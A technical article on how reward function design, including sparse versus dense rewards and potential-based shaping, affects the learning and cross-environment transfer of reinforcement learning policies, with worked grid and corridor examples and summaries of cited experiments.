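# Reward Function Design and the Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies Across Environments

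## How a reward can affect a policy after training has ended

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, language models. They also choose the reward, and two rewards that describe the same job can lead to different learning speeds and different final behaviour. The trained program is often used in a different environment from the one it learned in. For example, a robot trained in a simulator may be moved to a real workshop, or a game-playing program may be run on levels that were not part of its training. Reward design and transfer each have a large literature, and the two topics overlap in the question of whether the form of the training reward affects how well the learned behaviour works in a new environment.

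### The parts of the problem

The learner is called the agent, and the world it acts on is the environment. For example, the agent might be a robot on a floor of square cells, with a charging dock four cells to the east. At each step the robot is in some state (here, the cell it occupies) and takes an action (a move north, south, east or west). The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, such as 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for any other move. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the robot docks or runs out of time. The policy is the rule that maps the agent's observations to actions, and in current work it is usually a neural network.

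Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, which Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023), in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the next step and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, the robot's direct route of four moves has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. A detour of six moves has a return of 0.9⁵, about 0.590. Both routes end at the same dock with the same reward of 1, but the discount makes the shorter one better. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds, whatever the state.

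This kind of training usually uses one of two algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between collecting fresh experience and making several rounds of updates, with a clipping rule that removes the incentive to change the policy too much at once. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and maximises the reward plus a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the agent's actions.

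### Sparse and dense rewards

The dock reward is sparse because it stays at zero for almost every move and changes only on success. A dense reward varies at most steps. For example, the robot could receive, after each move, the number of cells by which that move brought it closer to the dock. Rewards can also fall between these extremes, and Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, measure how dense a reward is as the fraction of possible transitions whose reward exceeds the ordinary background value. They use this measure to rank rewards and set no threshold below which a reward counts as sparse. The background value need not be zero. A penalty of −1 for every step is still sparse, since it is the same whether the robot moves toward the dock or away from it, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups such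 step rewards with rewards given only at the goal.

Sparse rewards make exploration hard. A robot that has never docked has received a return of zero for everything it has tried, so it has no reason to favour one action over another. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe the expected return in this situation as flat. A learning algorithm that follows the slope of the return then acts more or less at random, and in a large environment random actions will almost never reach the goal. Their best-known example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning program that did well on many other Atari games, never scored above zero in 50 million frames of play. A distance reward, by contrast, gives the docking robot information from its first move.

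How much an agent learns from a reward depends on how often it already succeeds. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a video-generating model on puzzles with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. On mazes, which the model already solved 66.1% of the time, a thousand training steps raised the rate to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining matching dots, the rate only rose from 2.4% to 2.5%, because the model rarely found a solution to learn from.

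Even an agent that reaches the goal must still work out which of its many actions deserve credit for the result, a problem called credit assignment. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and illustrate it with a small decision problem in which the agent makes several choices but only the first affects the outcome. The reward at the end does not distinguish that choice from the others. A dense reward shortens the delay between an action and its feedback.

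Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separated the two difficulties in a model simple enough to solve on paper. The agent picks a sequence of velocities, and a bell-shaped reward around a target pays out according to where it ends up. With a wide bell the reward behaves like a penalty on distance. With a narrow one it is close to zero everywhere except at the target. When the agent starts far outside the bell, learning time grows roughly as

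e^(d²/2) / d²

where d is the initial distance from the target, in units of the bell's effective width (the agent's own random exploration widens it). By this formula an agent that starts five widths away needs more than fifty times as long as one that starts four away. Dividing the episode into more time steps made almost no difference to how long the agent took to learn to hit the target. The delayed reward only added a later phase, in which the agent straightened its path.

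Molinghen and Lenaerts found delay more damaging. They trained teams of agents in a grid game where the agents must cross laser beams that a teammate can block, and gave an extra reward for each crossing, either at once or one to four steps later. Reward density was the same in all five versions, but the sooner the reward came, the better the policy, averaged over 30 seeds (independent training runs). The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because Vastola and Rajan's equations follow the average update and leave out the random variation between episodes, which is a large part of what makes a late reward hard to attribute. Neither result supports treating density as a measure of difficulty. In another test, Molinghen and Lenaerts removed unrewarded moves from a small map, which raised the density slightly, and a randomly moving agent then found the exit less often.

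Dense rewards can trap a policy in a local optimum. If a wall stands between the robot and the dock, a reward for straight-line closeness can keep the robot stuck against the wall, because every way around it begins with moves that lose reward. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns of this problem and of distance terms that bias the final policy. Dense rewards can also speed up training without improving the result. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. It learned more slowly with a reward of −1 per step and +100 on success than with a dense reward, but performed just as well by the end of training.

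### What can change between source and target

The source environment is where the agent trained, and the target environment is where it then has to act. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the two as settings of a single underlying system, in which a "context" stays fixed during an episode and determines which version of the environment the agent meets.

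The layout or starting state may differ, as when the robot begins in another room or someone has moved the furniture. Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels, tests for this by training agents on 200 levels of a game and scoring them on the full range. The dynamics, or how the environment responds to an action, may also differ. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on simulated bodies with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then tested them at the usual values, which lie between the training settings, and at double, which lies outside them. The observations may differ while everything else stays the same, as when a camera shifts or the walls get a new colour. Other agents may behave in new ways. Kirk and colleagues leave that case out of their survey, though they note that other players can be treated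 mathematically as part of the dynamics. The move from simulation to reality usually combines several of these changes. The physics, images and starting states all shift, but the reward most likely stays the same.

If the task changes and the robot must now go to the front door instead of the dock, its old policy will still drive competently to the dock. Making the policy more robust would not help, because nothing in its observations indicates the new goal. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy often needs some indication of the goal when the reward varies. Jeen likewise treats generalisation to new tasks separately from generalisation to new dynamics, though benchmarks tend to mix the two. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 20 vary the reward, but none varies the reward alone.

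### Three routes from the reward to the new environment

Suppose the task stays the same but the environment changes after training has stopped and the network's weights are fixed. The policy maps observations to actions and receives no reward, so an engineer could delete the reward function from the software and the robot would move exactly as before. The reward can therefore affect performance in the target environment only through its earlier effect on the weights. That effect can arise in three ways.

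One way a reward can affect a policy after training is through the behaviour it made optimal. In this example, a stairwell is beside two of the cells on the robot's direct route, and the six-move detour avoids it. On a dry floor both routes always succeed, and the plain dock reward favours the direct route, with a return of 0.729 against 0.590 for the detour. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for each cell beside the stairs reduces the direct route's return to 0.558, so the detour becomes optimal. If both policies are then run on a wet floor, where the robot has a 10% chance of sliding down the stairs from each of those two cells, the direct policy reaches the dock 81% of the time and the detour policy 100% of the time. Their equal success rates on the dry floor would not have revealed this difference. Potential-based shaping cannot affect a policy in this way, because it adds terms of a special form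 that leave the optimal policy unchanged. That guarantee applies only to the optimal policy, which real training may not reach.

The reward also affects which states the agent visits while it learns. A network trained mostly in one corridor gets little correction elsewhere, so its actions in other rooms are closer to arbitrary. This does no harm in the source, where the policy never enters those rooms, but in the target a new starting point or a wheel slip may put the robot in one of them. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an agent's experience can become narrow even under a reward meant to broaden it. In a maze of nine locked rooms, an agent with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states explored widely at first, then settled into the shortest path between start and goal. The paper's search-based method spread outward more steadily. In the paper's tests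 on nine-room mazes, it also matched the strongest novelty-bonus agents at reaching the goal, so success in the source was a poor measure of coverage.

A reward that leads an agent to visit more states helps transfer only if the extra experience is useful in other environments, and the evidence that it is useful is encouraging but modest. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) found that when agents also trained on states an optimal policy would never need, their performance barely changed in training and improved slightly in unseen versions of the environment. The broader training could also make the agent's estimates of future return less accurate, so a reward that encourages the agent to visit every state may leave it with worse estimates for the states that matter.

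Finally, the reward affects which features of the observation the network learns to use. If the dock always stands under a green lamp, "go to the lamp" and "go to the dock" earn identical returns, so training does not favor one over the other. A policy that uses the lamp as a proxy for the dock would go to the wrong place in a target environment where the lamp is elsewhere. Making the reward denser need not help, because in this building a reward for approaching the dock also rewards approaching the lamp. But a different reward may make different features useful. For example, a penalty near the stairwell encourages the network to detect stairs.

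*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments as showing that deep reinforcement learning agents often overfit to the levels, visuals or physics they were trained on. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) used a mask to limit how much of the observation a policy could use. This could greatly improve results on unseen levels in games where a good player needs only a few details of the screen, though the researchers expected it to hurt results if the mask hid too much. The experiment changed the network's access to the observation but not the reward, so it supports only the link from features to transfer. Whether a given change of reward alters the features would have to be tested separately.

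The three routes are hard to separate in practice. If an experimenter trains one agent with a sparse reward and another with a dense one, then runs both in a new environment, the results combine all three effects. The sparse-reward agent may also perform poorly there because it had not finished learning, rather than because its policy transfers badly.

### Measuring what survives

The cleanest test is zero-shot transfer, in which the trained policy runs in the target environment with no further training. In fine-tuning, the agent instead continues to learn, either in the target or with a new reward. Because this training also uses a reward, the final result depends on both what the policy carried over and how well the new training went. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguish the agent's initial performance in the target,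 which they call jumpstart performance, from the level it eventually reaches. A reward could improve one and not the other. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) separates comparisons that ignore the time spent training in the source from those that count it. A reward that trains quickly has an advantage only when that time is counted.

Two natural measures of zero-shot transfer are performance in the target and retention, which is performance in the target divided by performance in the source. These measures can rank policies differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that policy A succeeds in 90% of episodes in the source and 50% in the target, while policy B succeeds in 60% and 45%. Policy A retains 56% of its performance and policy B retains 75%, so B transfers better by retention, but A is the better choice for anyone who needs the job done in the target.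 Policy B would have to retain more than 83% of its performance to do better than A there.

Retention is still useful to know. Kirk and colleagues discuss a similar measure, the generalisation gap, which is source performance minus target performance. The gap is 40 points for A and 15 for B. They argue that a smaller gap is sometimes preferable because test environments often differ considerably from the one where a policy will be deployed, and a policy whose performance changes little may offer more assurance there. But a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, because it performs equally badly everywhere. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking at target performance first and using the gap as a supplement, for example to break ties.

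Weak training in the source environment especially distorts the ratio of target score to source score. A policy that scores 4% in both environments has perfect retention. In *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024), agents continued to learn after the environment changed, and many of those that did best on the target task had done poorly on the source task or had never settled on a solution to it. Dividing by their source scores would have made them look even better.

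The ratio is also misleading when it is calculated from the training reward. If the reward is −1 per step, a robot that takes 10 steps to dock in the source environment and 20 in the target has returns of −10 and −20. Its apparent retention is 200%, although it took twice as long to dock. Returns under a distance reward and a dock reward are also in different units, so comparing policies trained with different rewards requires a task measure that is the same for all of them, such as the share of episodes in which the robot reaches the dock.

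## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers added the penalty beside the stairwell to change the docking robot's best route. They can also change the best policy by accident through reward shaping, which means adding rewards to the task reward only to make learning faster. The best-known example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward while heading toward the goal and lost nothing while heading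 back.

The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024), so a reward for arrival alone would have been very sparse. About twenty years later, researchers using newer algorithms trained a single agent to balance and steer to the goal without shaping. How much a task needs shaping therefore depends partly on the learning algorithm.

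A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, is enough to reproduce the mistake. The docking robot starts in cell 1, docking in cell 4 pays 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. Walking straight to the dock takes three moves and has a return of 0.9² = 0.81. Now suppose the designer adds a reward of 1 for every move that brings the robot closer to the dock, and nothing for moves away from it. The direct walk earns 1, then 1, then 2 (one for progress and one for docking), so its return is

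1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52

A robot that steps back and forth between cells 1 and 2 earns 1 on every other move and never stops:

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

Looping is now worth more than docking, and looping between cells 2 and 3 is worth even more, at 5.74. Subtracting 1 for each backward move would fix the problem for this robot, since the loop between cells 1 and 2 would then be worth only 0.53. But a designer would like to know in advance that a shaping term is safe, without checking every possible loop.

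### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that has this property. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number, typically higher for states that seem closer to success. Each move from a state s to a state s′ then earns, on top of the task reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

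The theorem is that this addition does not change which policies are optimal, even if Φ is a poor guess.

The proof is short. Take any episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, and add up the shaping terms with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. Everything in the middle cancels, and as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it, the shaped return is

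(original return) + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero where the episode ends, the middle term disappears. In an episode that never ends, the term tends to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy from a given start therefore gains the same constant, so the ranking of policies does not change.

Klassen's slides set out a second proof, which works one action at a time. Write Q*(s, a) for the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. This quantity satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits it into the next reward and the best value available after that:

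Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over random outcomes and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the average, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. So shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), which leaves the best action unchanged.

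For the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the dock: −4 in cell 0, −3 in cell 1, and so on up to 0 at the dock. The move from cell 1 to cell 2 earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, and the move back earns 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7. Continuing the sums gives these returns from cell 1:

| Reward | Loop between cells 1 and 2 | Walk to the dock | Advantage of docking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking only | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
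| Docking, plus 1 per move closer | 5.26 | 3.52 | −1.74 |
| Docking, plus potential-based shaping | 3.00 | 3.81 | 0.81 |

Looping still collects 3.00 in shaping reward, but so does docking, and so would any other behaviour from cell 1, because −Φ(1) = 3.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, may make a suboptimal policy optimal. Other shaping terms can still be harmless in a particular environment. The penalty of 1 for backward moves would have worked in the corridor, but its safety would have depended on the details of that corridor. A term that is safe under one environment's dynamics may stop being safe when an engineer retrains the agent under different ones.

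The result depends on the subtraction in F. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based shaping with direct shaping on a locomotion task. In direct shaping, the agent receives the value of Φ at every step rather than a reward for increasing it. If Φ is positive and rises toward the dock, the corridor robot could then earn more reward by waiting in cell 3 than by docking, which ends the episode.

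### The last state of an episode

The cancellation leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N), and implementations can go wrong here because the agent's actions determine which state comes last. Grześ gives an example with two exits from a starting state whose potential is 0. The first exit gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The second exit is the right choice, but with shaping the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the wrong exit whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

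The remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state an episode ends in, even if a time limit ends the episode in an otherwise ordinary state. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it and continue.

Setting the last potential to zero keeps the total correct, but the reward for the final step can be misleading. That reward is the task reward minus Φ(s), so with Φ equal to minus the distance, a robot that fell down a stairwell from a cell three moves away from the dock would receive +3 for the fall. Shaping would also add 3 in total to any other behaviour from that cell, so the fall would not become optimal. However, a learner that has never reached the dock lacks the experience to learn this and may try the fall again. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* derives a range for Φ that avoids the problem.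 If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and the agent's estimates start at zero, then Φ must lie between 0 and 1 in every state before the end. A potential of minus the distance satisfies the theorem but lies outside that range.

### Shaping as a set of starting guesses

Many algorithms learn by keeping an estimate of Q*(s, a), called a Q-value, for each state and action, and correcting it after every move. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts with the first learner's initial estimates plus Φ(s) for every action in state s. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experience, both learners change their estimates by the same amounts at every step.

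In the corridor, the second learner starts with an estimate of −3 for both actions in cell 1. If it moves east, it reaches a cell whose estimates are −2, so it corrects its estimate for "east" toward 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. If it moves west, it corrects its estimate for "west" toward 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6. Either correction makes it prefer east, long before it first docks. The corrections, +1.2 and −0.6, equal the shaping rewards the first learner would receive for those moves.

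The two learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, since adding the same number to every estimate leaves the differences between them unchanged. This covers the usual rules, including always taking the action with the highest estimate, doing so with occasional random moves, and softmax selection, which makes actions with higher estimates more likely. For environments with a limited number of separate states, Wiewiora advised setting the starting estimates and skipping the shaping rewards. In continuous environments, where a neural network or other approximation replaces the table, shaping may still be the easier way to provide the same information.

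A potential has the same effect as a set of starting value estimates, which helps explain why a correct potential can still produce slow learning. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, starting estimates below the true values can make the time to the first success grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, estimates above the true values keep the growth polynomial, because untried actions look attractive and the agent tries them systematically.

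*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* shows how sensitive shaping can be to the agent's initial value estimates. In an experiment on a 25-by-25 grid, the potential was the true optimal value of each state, which is the best available. An optimal move then earns a shaped reward of exactly zero, and any other move earns less. Agents whose estimates all started at 1 or all started at −1 still failed to settle on a good route within 100,000 steps. When estimates start at 1, every untried action looks better than an optimal one that the agent has already tried. When they start at −1, a poor action can look good because the agent tried it first. Starting at zero worked quickly but took a while to stabilise, and starting a hundredth away from zero removed that delay.

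Discounting can even give a shaping reward the wrong sign. If the corridor robot is in cell 0 and bumps into the west wall, it stays where it is and earns 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = +0.4. Moving east earns 1.3, so the robot will still prefer east once it has tried both actions, but if it tries the wall first, it may bump into it several more times. Positive potentials can instead penalize progress. In a longer corridor where Φ is the cell's number, moving from cell 10 to cell 11 earns 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1. In general, with a positive potential, any increase in Φ smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ earns a negative reward. Adding a suitable constant to Φ in every non-terminal state can make the rewards consistent with the starting estimates again. However, the constant reappears in the reward for the last step, where it can make every way of ending the episode look good or every way look bad.

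### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem compares policies under two rewards in a single environment. Its proof also applies to suboptimal policies. Shaping adds the same constant to every policy's value, so a policy that falls 0.05 short of optimal with shaping also falls 0.05 short without it. The theorem does not determine which policy a training run of limited length will produce.

That gap can be large. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents on MysteryPath, a grid game with an invisible path to the goal. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it. When agents were rewarded only for success, their average success rate was between 6% and 20%, depending on the network. The researchers then added a penalty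 of 1/128 for each step off the path. The penalty was not potential-based, but it did not change the best policy, because a perfect player never leaves the path. The success rate fell to zero for all six networks, over ten seeds each. The agents had learned to move around on tiles they knew to be safe until time ran out.

A second gap is that the agent's policy gets little correction in states it rarely visits. In the corridor, a policy that walks into the west wall whenever it is in cell 0 still earns 0.81 from cell 1, but it would fail completely in a target environment where the robot starts in cell 0. Shaping may make such a policy more likely, because the distance potential discourages the move into cell 0 from the first attempt, whereas an unshaped learner wanders in and out of that cell before it first finds the dock. Wiewiora's result also implies that the potential does not replace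 the missing experience, because it amounts to giving every action in a state the same starting estimate. A table-based learner therefore has no preference between actions in a state it has never visited.

The theorem also doesn't help a frozen policy when the goal moves, since the robot will keep going to the old dock with or without shaping. If the robot is retrained, the theorem applies to the new task, even if the designer forgets to update Φ. Suppose the robot starts in cell 3, the dock is now in cell 0, and Φ is still minus the distance to cell 4. The first two moves toward the new dock earn −0.8 and −0.7, while a move toward the old dock earns +1. The last move into the new dock earns 4, which is the task reward of 1 plus 3 from setting the final potential to zero. The route's shaped return is 1.81, exactly 1 more than its unshaped return of 0.81, and every other policy from cell 3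 also gains 1. Docking is therefore still optimal, but the robot has to make two moves with negative rewards before it can discover this, and in a large building it might have to make hundreds.

### Learning a potential on earlier tasks

An outdated potential misleads the agent because it describes places in the old environment. A potential that depends on something with the same meaning in every environment could remain useful. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2006) built agents that learn such a potential. In an earlier technical report, they illustrate the idea with a robot that has to find a heat source in one building after another. Its map of the first building is useless in the second, but its temperature gauge works in both, and the robot can learn that warmer usually means closer.

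The method describes each state in two ways. One description identifies the state within the current task, like a position on the map, and the agent uses it for ordinary reinforcement learning. The other contains only sensor readings that keep their meaning across tasks. After solving a task, the agent fits a simple function that maps the sensor readings to its value estimates for the states it visited. In the next task, it starts with an empty value table and uses the fitted function for its first estimate of each new state. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this is the same as using the function as a shaping potential.

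Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*, give the fuller set of results. The agent had to move and turn a rod among obstacles until its tip touched a target, with a reward of −1 per action and 1,000 for success. The rod's tip could detect signals from five beacons, one of which was at the target. Agents practised in workspaces 10 or 15 units wide before a test in one 40 units wide, where the shortest solution took 69 steps. Without practice, an agent needed more than 100,000 steps to reach the target for the first time. After one practice task it needed at most just over 70,000, and after six it needed between 20,000 and 40,000. When three beacons surrounded the target instead of one marking it, an agent needed about 25,000 steps or fewer after a single practice task.

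The learned potential helped only in the early episodes. Agents that used it found the target sooner, but then had to correct estimates that were too high. They took about as many episodes to settle on a final route as agents whose estimates all started at an optimistic 500, and slightly more than agents whose estimates started at zero.

Konidaris and colleagues also measured the effect of changing what the sensor means. They trained agents with a beacon exactly on the target, then tested them with the beacon displaced by varying amounts of random noise. The learned potential still helped as long as the beacon's position contained at least as much signal as noise. When the position was completely random, an agent could take nearly four times as long as one with no practice to reach the target for the first time. At any lower level of noise, agents recovered after the first episode and within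 a few more outperformed agents that learned from scratch.

The experiments measured learning speed in the target environment and not zero-shot transfer, since the agents carried over no policy. They show that a reward component can transfer separately from the behaviour it helped to train, provided that the new task rewards the same thing. Konidaris and colleagues make this a condition of the method, because the old values contain no useful information about the new ones unless the reward follows the same rule in every task.

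### Potentials from a vision-language model

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, obtained a potential without either a human designer or a series of practice tasks. They used a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. The agent first explores without help while the program saves camera images. At intervals the program draws pairs of these images at random and gives them to the vision-language model with a short description of the goal. The model has to answer which image is closer to that goal. A second, smaller network then learns to give each image a score r that accounts for the answers, on the assumption that the probability of preferring image i to image j is

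exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

The potential is Φ = 0.9 × σ(r), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The factor of 0.9 keeps Φ below the goal reward of 1, for the reason given earlier, and Φ is zero in terminal states. Each time the scores change, the program recalculates the shaping rewards in the agent's stored experience and continues training with SAC. The theorem still holds when the potential changes during training.

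Müller and Kudenko tested their method on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, four from the Meta-World collection and three from a simulated kitchen. They compared it with the sparse task reward alone and with a dense reward that people had designed using information hidden from the agent. They also compared it with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that also learns scores from a vision-language model but uses them directly as a reward. To make that comparison fair, they added the sparse reward to RL-VLM-F as well. They judged all four by the return under the original sparse reward, averaged over five seeds.

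Many of the model's answers were wrong. The experimenters checked 10,000 comparisons per task, where always choosing the same side would have been right 49.5% of the time. The model's accuracy was 75.3% for opening a microwave, 70.2% for turning on a stove burner, 60.4% for a light switch, 59.4% for pressing a button and 54.7% for opening a window. It was no better than guessing for opening a door (48.5%) and opening a drawer (47.7%). In the Meta-World tasks, the model also chose the second image at least 80% of the time.

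Even so, the potential-based method learned faster than the sparse reward on all five tasks where the labels were better than chance. On the button and window tasks, every run approached the best policy within 200,000 steps. On the button task, the method also learned faster than the human-designed reward, which is not potential-based and can lead to a suboptimal policy. RL-VLM-F did about as well as the potential-based method on the window and microwave tasks, but its errors interfered with learning a good policy on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. On the door and drawer tasks, where the labels were no better than chance, the potential improved only slightly on the sparse reward and did not match the human-designed one.

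To isolate the effect of wrong labels, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model on the door task with a program that gave correct answers at a fixed rate, and ran 20 seeds at each rate. Learning became faster once 60% of the labels were right. When most or all of the labels were wrong, agents tended to do worse at first than with the sparse reward, because the potential drew them away from the door. They still learned the task and eventually overtook the sparse-reward agents. The theorem explains why the wrong labels did not change the goal of learning, but not why they helped. Müller and Kudenko suggest that being pushed in any direction may have made exploration more efficient. A potential with every label reversed is much like one left over from a task with the opposite goal, so the result is some evidence that retraining with an outdated Φ can succeed. But each agent was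 trained and tested in the same environment, with only the object's position varying in the Meta-World tasks, so the results do not show how well the finished policies transfer.

### How far ahead the agent has to look

A potential is useful when the next reward alone is a poor guide to the best action. Malegaonkar and colleagues formalize this as potential sparsity, which they define by comparing two policies. The first always chooses the action with the highest expected reward on the next step, breaking ties at random. The second does the same after γφ(s′) − φ(s) is added to the reward, where φ is a potential. The original reward is potentially sparse if some φ gives the second policy a higher return than the first under the original reward, and potentially dense if no φ does. When φ is the optimal value of each state, the shaped next-step reward already accounts for all later rewards,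 so the second policy is optimal.

Potential sparsity doesn't depend on how often a reward arrives, as the corridor shows. The docking reward is potentially sparse because both moves earn nothing in cells 0 to 2, so the short-sighted robot wanders. A reward of −1 per step arrives on every move, but it is also potentially sparse because both moves still earn the same amount. Suppose instead that the robot could only move forward until cell 3, where it chose between docking and driving past. The docking reward would still arrive at most once per episode, but it would be potentially dense because it would immediately follow the only decision that matters. Potential sparsity also doesn't show whether a reward describes the right task. Under the faulty reward of 1 per move closer, the short-sighted robot goes straight to the dock, but that reward is potentially sparse because the robot needs lookahead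 to discover that looping earns more.

Malegaonkar and colleagues developed the definition for tasks in which the agent cannot see the full state and has to remember what it saw earlier. They therefore apply it only after checking whether the reward depends on the memory that the task requires. The check uses a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks just enough of the past to calculate the reward. In MysteryPath, the machine does not need to track the path, because the reward depends only on reaching a visible goal. Such a reward, which they call structurally sparse, gives the agent no direct feedback on whether it has remembered the path. A reward is structurally dense if every machine that reproduces the expected return has to contain the required memory. They proved that when a reward is both structurally and potentially dense, the short-sighted policy that uses the machine's memory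 is optimal.

Their experiments support the view that frequency describes a reward poorly, but they test the new definition less directly. In MysteryPath, a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path raised the success rate of one network, RetNet, from 16% to 75%. A reward that arrived about as often, but for stepping back onto familiar tiles, lowered the rate from 16% to 7%. The second reward was also much smaller, at 0.1/128 each time, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of purpose.

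A memory task called TinyReproduce offers a closer test. The agent sees ten symbols and has to repeat them in reverse order. One version gives a tenth of the reward for each correct symbol, and the other gives the same total at the end. The definition separates the two versions because only the first rewards a correct choice immediately. Yet the two networks that learned the task well, GRU and LSTM, succeeded about 90% of the time in both, so the need to look further ahead made almost no difference to their final success rate. Malegaonkar and colleagues state that their theorem describes the planning problem, not the course of training.

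## Robot arms: a distance reward, a contact reward and a time penalty compared

Reaching for a target is a common test task in robot learning, and its reward can be either dense or sparse. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three rewards for this task and found that the reward with the slowest training produced the best policies.

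### Three rewards for one task

Their simulated arm, called Reacher, has two links that move in a plane. At each step the policy observes the position and velocity of the fingertip and its offset from a randomly placed target, then sets the torque at both joints. The difficulty depends on the size of the target. The designer wants the fingertip to get to the target quickly and stay there. The three set-ups were:

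| Set-up | Reward at each step | When the episode ends |
|---|---|---|
| Distance reward | Minus the distance to the target, or +1 inside it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact reward | +1 inside the target, 0 elsewhere | After 1,000 steps |
| Time penalty | −1 | When the fingertip is in the target and almost still |

Under the time penalty, the episode continues when the agent runs out of time. The arm moves to a new starting position, the target stays where it was, and the agent receives an extra penalty for the reset. For example, with a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that times out three times and then arrives in 25 steps has an undiscounted return of −(3 × 120 + 25) = −385.

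Vasan and colleagues used SAC with the same settings to train 30 policies for each combination of reward and task version. Training was fastest with the distance reward, somewhat slower with the contact reward, and slowest and most variable between runs with the time penalty. The researchers then ran every final policy for 500 episodes of 5,000 steps and counted how many steps it took to reach the target and how many it spent there. These counts measure task performance in the same way for all three rewards.

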